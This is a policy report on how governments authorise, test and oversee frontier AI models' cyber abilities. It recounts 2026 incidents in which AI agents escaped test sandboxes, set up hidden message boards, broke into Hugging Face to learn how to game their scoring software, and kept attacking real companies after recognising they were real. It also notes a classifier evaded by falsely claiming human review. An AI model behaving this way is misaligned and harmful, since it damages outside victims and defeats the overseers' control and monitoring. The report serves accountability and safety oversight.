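### White House rules and public inventories

Two White House memos from April 2025 set rules for AI across civilian government. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, those with serious effects on people's rights or safety, it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and directs them to protect their data, avoid dependence on a single supplier, and stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent. A third memo, M-26-04, from December 2025, directs agencies buying language models to ask for basic documentation,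 such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a model or system card (a developer's summary of a model's abilities and test results).

These rules put most of the duties on agencies, which can pass them on to a developer as contract conditions. A system card might mention a test incident, but the developer writes the card and decides how much detail to include.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Readers can learn from an inventory that an agency has a particular AI tool and what it is for, which is often enough to write a precise FOIA request. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish one. So CISA's use of Mythos to scan government code would ordinarily belong in a public inventory, but the NSA's use of the same model would not.

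The memos also exclude AI that forms part of a national security system. The Pentagon's July 2026 deviation memo gives the legal definition, which covers systems used for intelligence, command of military forces or weapons, and any system that is always protected as classified. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except those that do routine administrative work such as payroll or personnel management. An unclassified army payroll system would therefore normally fall under the White House rules, although the Pentagon's exemption means it would not appear in a public inventory. Most offensive cyber work is outside both the White House rules and the inventory.

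### What authorisation examined when GPT-5.6 arrived

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026. Federal customers could use them a day later through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had received FedRAMP Moderate authorisation in April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. Also in July, a combination of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the series, escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

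If the intrusion took place in July, as Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports, the first federal agencies had access to the models no more than nine days after it, and possibly before it. The timing is therefore poor evidence that officials knew about the breach and approved the models anyway. Nextgov/FCW describes federal access as coming weeks after the breach, which may be true of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff got the models in late July.

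A new model seems to need little approval of its own, because the certificate belongs to the cloud service. OpenAI added the models to a service that already had one. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification*, the provider itself decides what type of change it is making. A "transformative" change, such as a major new capability that alters how customers use the service, needs an in-depth assessment. An "adaptive" change needs much less, and an earlier version of the rules let the provider give notice up to ten business days after finishing it. Routine changes need no notice.

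A model that is much better at hacking could reasonably count as transformative, particularly if agencies will use it for security work. A provider could also argue that the model is a newer version of a chatbot that assessors have already examined, running on the same servers with the same data protections. Nextgov/FCW does not report which category OpenAI chose.

An assessor would probably not have examined the environment where the breach began. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) covers resources likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. An internal research environment with no connection to the federal service would fall outside that scope, so even a careful assessor could learn nothing about how OpenAI contains a model during a cyber test.

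The authorisation still has value, because agencies upload sensitive documents to ChatGPT and somebody should check that other customers can't read them. The test also differed from ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards and was running a more capable research prototype alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials had some contact with the models before release, since OpenAI's early testing with selected partners included "engagement with the U.S. government". But FedRAMP's scope and change rules do not make certification depend on what such testing finds.

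FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, seems to think a developer's wider security practices matter. At a conference on July 23, after the breach, he was asked about security and said of companies that are careless about it, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." FedRAMP's incident rules clearly let him pursue corrective action when a provider fails to report a threat to federal data. It is much less clear that he could act against a provider because its model had broken into a private company.

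The decision then falls largely to each agency, which must authorise its own systems and set what a model may connect to. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told Nextgov/FCW that a federal version of the Hugging Face incident could begin with authorised security testing. An agency planning such a test would need to know two things that a FedRAMP certificate for the chatbot does not establish: how the model behaves when the quickest way to finish a task would exceed its limits, and whether anything would physically stop it from connecting to an outside server.

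## How cyber tests for public bodies are run and what is published about them

A FedRAMP certificate does not cover a model's behaviour, so someone has to test that separately. Public bodies run two main kinds of cyber test with frontier models. In a red-team exercise, testers use the model as a tool to learn about an agency's own systems and network. In a capability evaluation, CAISI or UK AISI gives the model a practice network to attack to learn what the model can do.

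| | Red-team exercise on an agency's systems | Capability evaluation by CAISI or UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker get into this network? | How good is this model at attacking? |
| Target | The agency's real network, or a copy of it | Practice networks and puzzles that testers can reuse with other models |
| Permission | From the network's owner, and from the developer to use its model | From the developer, usually under a voluntary agreement |
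| Main result | Flaws to repair | A score to compare with other models' scores |
| Control of the results | The agency | The institute and the developer, as their agreement provides |
| What the public usually sees | Nothing | Some of the scores |

The two institutes also test developers' products and safeguards by attacking them. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and its team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, according to OpenAI.

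### The stages of a test

Testers need permission before they start, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation. Owners can authorise attacks on their own machines, but an agency cannot authorise attacks on someone else's, so if a supplier hosts its payroll, the supplier has to agree to the test too. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by intelligence agencies. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would generally have to show that a person meant to get in, which would be difficult if a model accidentally went beyond the machines it was allowed to test.

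Testers also need the developer's permission to use its model for attacks. The NSA's red teams got permission through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to its Mythos model. DiMolfetta reported that, according to an unnamed official, the teams later lost access to the model because their authority to use it came through that programme. A red team with legal authority to attack a network can therefore lose its main tool when the developer's programme changes.

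The network's owner and the testers then agree on the scope, usually in written "rules of engagement" that list the addresses the testers may attack, the methods they may not use and the people to phone if something breaks. A human tester who found a forgotten password for an outside payroll company's server would probably realise that the server was off limits. A model might use the password anyway, so the testers should put the permitted addresses in its instructions and set a firewall to block all others.

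Next the testers choose an environment. A live network gives the most realistic result, but an attack on it can interrupt people's work. A copy is safer, though it may lack an old server or neglected account that a real attacker would use. Capability evaluations usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated network with no real users. The range must be reliably isolated from real networks. In one set of tests, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

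The testers may also switch off some of the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an attack will score zero on a hacking test even if it could have written one. Testers who want to know what a model can do use a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses.

Developers also remove safeguards to help testers find weaknesses in the safeguards themselves. Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also saw live scores from the classifiers, which are separate programs that check a conversation for dangerous content. These scores helped them work out what to change in the next attempt.

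Removing a model's refusals is riskier in a cyber test than in most others. When testers ask such a model about biological weapons, it mainly produces text, which they can keep private. If it has hacking tools, it acts on computers, possibly before anyone has read its plan, and the firewall and human supervisors have to catch mistakes that a more cautious model might have avoided.

Supervisors can record every command and set an alarm for any contact with an unlisted address. In a red-team exercise, the agency often does not warn its defenders, because it also wants to know whether they notice the attack. A few officials who know about the exercise watch both sides and can stop it. If an AI model carries out the attack, they probably also need an automatic cut-off, because the model can run many commands in the time a person takes to read one.

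The testers should decide in advance what will end the test, such as reaching the target, running out of time, damaging a service or touching anything outside the scope. The model also needs a working way to give up. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in January 2026 a version of Claude tried to abandon an impossible task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The model broke into a stranger's machine and carried on until it had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

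Who controls the results of a test depends on whose secrets they contain. An agency that tests its own network can classify the report, even if a developer's engineers helped produce it. When an institute tests a model, its agreement with the developer determines who may publish what. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their agreements, but neither description includes the text, so readers cannot check whether an institute could publish a bad result over the company's objections.

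### The NSA's exercise with Mythos

The public learned of the most important known exercise from a brief remark in Congress. On June 11, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI that also covered exports of advanced chips to China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said at the hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

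Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the quotation, in which Warner adds "thank God it was Anthropic". He thought a less ethical company might have been less careful, and that the country should not depend on voluntary tests.

The Economist later quoted the remark about classified systems. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts how social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach" over the following weekend, although the NSA had confirmed nothing. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, warned on X against taking Warner literally. He thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and said it had been a mistake to leave out such caveats. He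 also relayed a US official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks.

On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more careful account, which SecurityWeek republished. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a testing exercise, and that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems. It found some within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

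The official's account rules out the viral story of an outside attack, but it does not settle whether Mythos got in. The official's statement would still be accurate if the model found a flaw in an hour and exploited it the next day. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) goes a little too far in saying there is no claim that any real system was compromised. Taken literally, Warner's words are such a claim, although they are second-hand and at least one official disputes them.

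The refusals to comment are weak evidence for any version, because the NSA would probably decline to discuss a classified test whatever the result. They do leave the public dependent on a senator's memory of a conversation and on officials who will not give their names. Nobody has published a report of the exercise, and several things that would determine its significance remain unknown:

- **Which systems did the testers attack?** "Almost all" could refer to a dozen networks or several hundred.
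- **Were they live systems or copies?** The Next Web describes tests on the agencies' own classified environments. Virtual Uncle, a blog, thinks the testers used replicas but gives no evidence for it.
- **What access did Mythos start with?** Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so somebody presumably gave the model a way in. An employee's account and a map of the network would have made its job much easier.
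- **What counted as success?** It could have been a suspected flaw, a working exploit or full control of a server.
- **How much did people help?** The Associated Press account has Anthropic working with the agencies, but does not explain whether its staff chose targets or ran the model.
- **How long would skilled people have taken?** Warner contrasted hours with weeks, but no published comparison with a human team or another model supports those figures.
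- **Did Mythos stay within its scope?** None of the public accounts mentions a test incident, but an incident could be in a classified report that outsiders will not see for decades.

The exercise is reasonable evidence that a frontier model can quickly find weaknesses in well-defended systems. It would be much stronger evidence if the NSA released the number of systems involved, the model's starting access and the definition of success. These facts might reveal little to an attacker, especially if the agency had already fixed the flaws.

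### What CAISI and UK AISI publish

The institutes' work depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic joined early, and Anthropic's arrangement grew from initial consultations into ongoing access at various stages of a model's development. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the US government access to models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

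UK AISI has published results that readers can analyse. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to show that the model can complete the range. Readers can make both judgements because the institute published the number of attempts. No one has published that number for the NSA's exercise. The success rates do not show how the model behaved, such as whether it tried to leave the practice network during a failed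 attempt.

CAISI has also published evaluations, but it has been better placed to criticise foreign models than American ones. In September 2025 it released a detailed report that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek unfavourably with American ones. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the company's models, whereas it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model. The two institutes did publish joint reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, so agreements of this kind can allow publication.

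Some of the most detailed accounts of the institutes' tests come from the companies, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on September 12, 2025. Anthropic said testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so effectively that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the one weakness. OpenAI said UK AISI's reports had led to engineering fixes, changes to policy enforcement and further classifier training. It also relayed the institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

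These accounts are useful because they name specific failures, but the companies chose the examples, and most are reported together with a fix. Neither company said how many flaws remained unfixed, or whether it had decided not to act on any concerns the institutes raised. An institute could publish both facts in a short annual summary without helping anyone attack a model.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

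Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, nine days before Warner's remark. It directed several agencies to design a process for testing models' cyber abilities early:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a classified set of tests determines the threshold.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
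3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may itself happen well before any public release. The government would get a model like Mythos before the companies in Project Glasswing. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

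A month is probably enough to run a standard set of hacking tests, but it is short for testing safeguards thoroughly. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards in repeated rounds of attack and repair from May 2025 until at least the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic found that sustained work exposes more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation.

The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but notes how much official machinery it creates. The order gives the main decision to an intelligence agency and only a consulting role to NIST. It does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

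On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

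The government has good reason to classify the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. This doesn't justify classifying the whole framework, since the government could publish the deadlines, the appeal procedure and the rules on what it may do with a model without revealing the questions.

### The report that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

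Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model to test beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

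Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. British officials reportedly suspect a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, in line with the Trump administration's wishes. The unpublished US framework might also restrict sharing with foreign governments, a question Conner raises. Straight Arrow notes that the institute had already lost access to Mythos once in 2026, when the model went offline under the June directive on foreign nationals. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute, or it may have run out of time before the launch.

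General hostility to foreign testing seems a less likely reason, because Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the time of the report. A day after the report appeared, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR can provide independent scrutiny, but it does not answer to the British government or Parliament. Liam Byrne, a British MP, wrote that Britain cannot lead on AI security if its institute cannot test the most advanced models before release. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, the episode shows how little a voluntary agreement guarantees, since UK AISI had worked with the company for more than a year and had published some of the best evidence about Mythos.

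### When one government buys, tests and restricts a model

The US government used Mythos, tested it and restricted it within a few months. Axios reported that by April 2026 the NSA had the model and CAISI was testing it. At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June the administration forced the model offline. Different officials made these decisions, and large governments are often inconsistent. Under the June order, however, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered and also runs an agency that wants to use them.

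That could distort the decision in either direction. An agency that relies on a model for its own hacking might play down a problem that could lead to restrictions. It might also set the threshold low so that more models are covered, since developers may let it examine covered models before almost anyone else. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model during those 30 days. Those limits might bar the NSA from using it in operations, but outsiders cannot check while the framework is secret.

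The mixture of roles could also make developers less open. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI found several universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic presented this as a success. In June 2026 the government forced the company to disable two models after a dispute over a reported jailbreak, according to The Next Web. Developers might now be less willing to help officials find jailbreaks. No public evidence shows that any company has held back for this reason, and a developer that refused testing might look as if it had something to hide.

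The best argument for government testing is that some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Anthropic says government testers have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the methods of likely attackers. A private tester without a security clearance cannot examine a classified network or compare a model's techniques with what intelligence agencies have learned about a foreign hacking unit. Giving outsiders that information would create new risks.

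Much of a cyber evaluation does not require secret information. UK AISI can publish scores from its cyber ranges, and private firms run capture-the-flag tests for developers. The need for secrecy therefore justifies having cleared officials do the classified part, but not making the same agency both the judge of the threshold and a customer for the model. CAISI could set the threshold with the NSA's advice, and an inspector general with the right clearances could check how the NSA uses its early access. CAISI would not be completely neutral, because its parent department also promotes American business, but unlike the NSA it does not run hacking operations.

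### Repairing, disclosing or keeping a flaw

How an agency should handle a flaw depends partly on who else has it. If an employee has left a password in a shared file, the agency can change the password without telling anyone outside. A flaw in a commercial product affects every other customer, and normally only the manufacturer can fix it properly. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and both stay quiet until a patch is ready. CAISI did this with the ChatGPT Agent flaws.

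An intelligence agency can also keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign systems that run the same product. The NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos model on Microsoft security flaws, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which bugs the model had found or whether the agency already knew about them. If the NSA told Microsoft about a new flaw, Microsoft's customers everywhere would become safer, including the NSA's targets.

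The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House published the charter in November 2017:

1. An agency that finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, which have five business days to agree or object.
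3. If the agencies cannot agree, a board that includes the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury can decide by majority vote.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations against how many people use the product and how likely an enemy is to find the flaw. Civilian departments have a vote on the board, which acts as a check on the NSA.

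The exceptions weaken that check. A classified annex covers flaws that are subject to agreements with partners or that agencies use in sensitive operations. The agency reports these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the other members are told only how many there are. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, but said it had not bought the technical details and so could not submit the flaw for review. A contract with an AI developer could presumably also prevent a review if it restricted what the agency could do with the results.

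The charter also excludes misconfigurations, so the forgotten password in the invented payroll test would never reach the board, even though it opens an outside company's server. The board was designed to decide whether to tell manufacturers about flaws in their products, not to warn the victim of a test incident.

The US government has published few counts of the flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure does not show how long the agency kept the flaws or whether it used them before disclosing them. A 2019 law requires an annual report to Congress, with an unclassified appendix that gives the number of flaws disclosed. The first public count, for 2023, was 39. Ten of those had gone through the government's review process in an earlier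 year, so the government had presumably kept them for a time. The count did not include flaws the government was still keeping, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

Britain has a procedure comparable to the American one, which its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018. GCHQ's default position is to disclose a flaw, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent official, oversees the process. The board in the American process consists entirely of government agencies with interests of their own.

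AI could overwhelm a process that disclosed 39 flaws in a year. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers during earlier evaluations, according to The Next Web. Most of those findings belonged to Anthropic and its partners, who could report them without asking the board. But if an NSA exercise found even a few hundred flaws in commercial products, the board would have to decide on most of them by category or delay decisions on them.

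AI should also change some decisions about whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. A secret flaw is valuable only while others fail to find it, and the security experts who opposed the June directive said other models could do much of what Mythos does. If they are right, a rival government with a good model may soon find the same flaw, which strengthens the case for telling the manufacturer. Secrecy might still make sense when the flaw is in specialised foreign equipment that few people can examine.

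The June order created another possible way to get software flaws patched. It directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. This could save companies from scanning the same code twice and flooding volunteer programmers with duplicate reports. But the order does not mention the VEP, so companies cannot tell from it whether the NSA may use a flaw reported to the clearinghouse before the patch arrives.

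## The 2026 incidents in which tests reached real systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems in tests. OpenAI's agents also misused outside websites. All of this happened in the developers' own training and testing, and there is no public evidence that a government body commissioned any of it. The closest case to a government-commissioned test is one that UK AISI ran for itself in July, in which agents targeted real people and organisations. No test incident has become public from an exercise on an agency's own network, such as the NSA's with Mythos, but agencies usually keep such results secret.

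The incidents still matter for government work because agencies use the same models and may also test them with some safeguards switched off. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), and a later version, Mythos 5, was involved in two of the incidents. Nextgov/FCW reported that federal agencies can also use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it emerged that some of the websites OpenAI's agents had misused belonged to the US government.

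| Event | First detection | By whom | Victims told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 10–13 | Break-in by July 16; OpenAI's role on July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 20 or 21 | Before OpenAI's announcement, according to an unnamed source | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI; technical report August 26 |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | July 24 | Anthropic | From July 27 | No date given | July 30 |
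| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into another organisation, January | August | Anthropic | By September | No date given | September |
| Agents in a UK AISI test target people and organisations, July 25–28 | July 28 | UK AISI | GitHub before August 4 | July 28 (UK AISI is part of government) | August 4 |
| Meta's models break into real systems before release | No date given | Not stated | No date given | No date given | By August 26 |
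| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board for about two months | By June | The wiki's moderators | No known notice | European Commission, by September 7 | September 4 by researchers; September 5 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents reach at least 12 more websites | No date given | Outside researchers | No date given | No date given | By September 9 |
| OpenAI agents use Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Census Bureau sites in unexpected ways | No date given | OpenAI, partly with outside data | No date given | No date given | September 25 |
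| Agents that appear to be OpenAI's try to hack an Education Department site, June 17 | By September 25 | Transluce, a research lab | September 25 | September 25 | September 25 |

Meta's case is the least documented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions it in half a sentence, without giving a date or identifying a victim.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

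A long gap between an incident and its announcement can have two causes. Detection is slow when nobody at the responsible organisation realises that its model has reached an outside system. Disclosure is slow when somebody there does know, but the victims or the public hear nothing. The dates allow a rough calculation for most of the cases:

- **Hugging Face:** OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in on July 11 to trace it to its own agents, and one more day to tell the public.
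- **Anthropic's first three incidents:** The earliest went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic then took three days to start telling the victims and six to tell the public.
- **Anthropic's fourth incident:** Detection took between six and eight months, and disclosure a matter of weeks.
- **UK AISI:** Detection took three days and publication another seven.
- **The German wiki:** OpenAI staff reportedly knew for weeks before the public did.
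- **The Education Department:** The department heard 100 days after the attempt, and it heard from outsiders.

Slow detection caused nearly all the delay in reporting the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. A stricter reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that delay, because such deadlines usually start at discovery, as the Pentagon's 72-hour rule does. Anthropic began notifying victims about three days after it discovered the incidents, so it would have come close to meeting that rule even though the first break-in had happened months earlier. Better monitoring would have helped those victims much more. In the wiki case, however, a deadline might have forced OpenAI to disclose the incident sooner.

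### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages, and used the same service to post messages to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message appeared on May 12, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access came on May 26.

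OpenAI had at least three chances to understand what was happening before anyone outside suffered serious harm:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reported.
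- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again with a new board.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble by then but did not know of a victim, so the delay counts as slow detection. But escalation was also part of the problem, because a more sensitive alarm would not have helped if staff still decided the test could continue.

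The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face, still investigating an unknown attacker, used a Chinese AI model for the analysis because the safety controls on American models got in the way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own*.

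An OpenAI security alert finally led staff to the agents on July 19, and they made the connection to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before announcing its role on July 21, according to an unnamed source cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It described the message board at a security conference on August 5 but did not give an account of the missed warnings until its technical report on August 26, 36 days after the first announcement.

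METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, but they suspected that the software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI later found that its own version of the software made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

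### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day after finding suspicious transcripts. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, which involved six runs and dated back to April. It began notifying the victims on July 27 and was still trying to reach one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Neither of the two it had reached had noticed the break-in.

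Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random sample of several hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed all six, so only a search of the whole set was likely to reveal the problem.

All six runs were capture-the-flag tests. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact the connection was open:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but the model did not stop.
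- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

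The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. They did have their ordinary safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that testers sometimes use, but that training did not prevent the incidents. An agency that asked for a version with fewer refusals would be removing this layer of protection.

The first review missed an incident because the AI-driven search Anthropic used to select transcripts overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR's investigation. The tests showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator-level access, collected more credentials and read one person's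 private information.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check on the method, and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July review, but it still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude, and there may be milder incidents that Anthropic has not described.

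### Irregular and the tests nobody was watching

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a contractor that designs and helps to run cyber evaluations. Such contractors give a developer a wider range of tests than it could build alone, and some independence from its own staff. But a misunderstanding between the two companies left a route to the internet open. The route was open by January, and neither company noticed until late July.

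Monitoring could have caught at least some of the break-ins as they happened. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even checking the network traffic daily might have been enough. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Shared responsibility probably made this neglect easier. Anthropic was paying Irregular, a specialist, for a suitable environment, so it had some reason to think Irregular had sealed it. Anthropic also had its own records of what Claude did, and Irregular could have expected it to read them. Neither assumption appears in the companies' published statements, so this is an inference from how they divided the work. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social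 engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular called the field "deeply complex" and presented the discoveries as a reason for more rigorous testing. It also promised a white paper.

Anthropic decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is sensible, because a developer can stop supplying its model if a contractor's environment is not ready. But bringing the work in-house would not be enough on its own. OpenAI ran its tests on its own infrastructure, and what the team that saw the message board in May knew still did not reach the people handling the outage in July.

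A test for a public body could involve even more parties. Suppose the tax agency in the invented payroll example hired a contractor to host the practice copy. The agency would know which outside servers were off limits, the contractor would see the network traffic, and the developer would have the model's transcript. Each would hold part of the evidence that the model had gone beyond the test's limits, but it might be that none of them thought it was responsible for watching for this.

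### From the test set-up to the models' behaviour

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and test environment around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not want. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it had false information about the environment it was in.

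In September, Anthropic (2026) changed its assessment and also blamed the models. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them.

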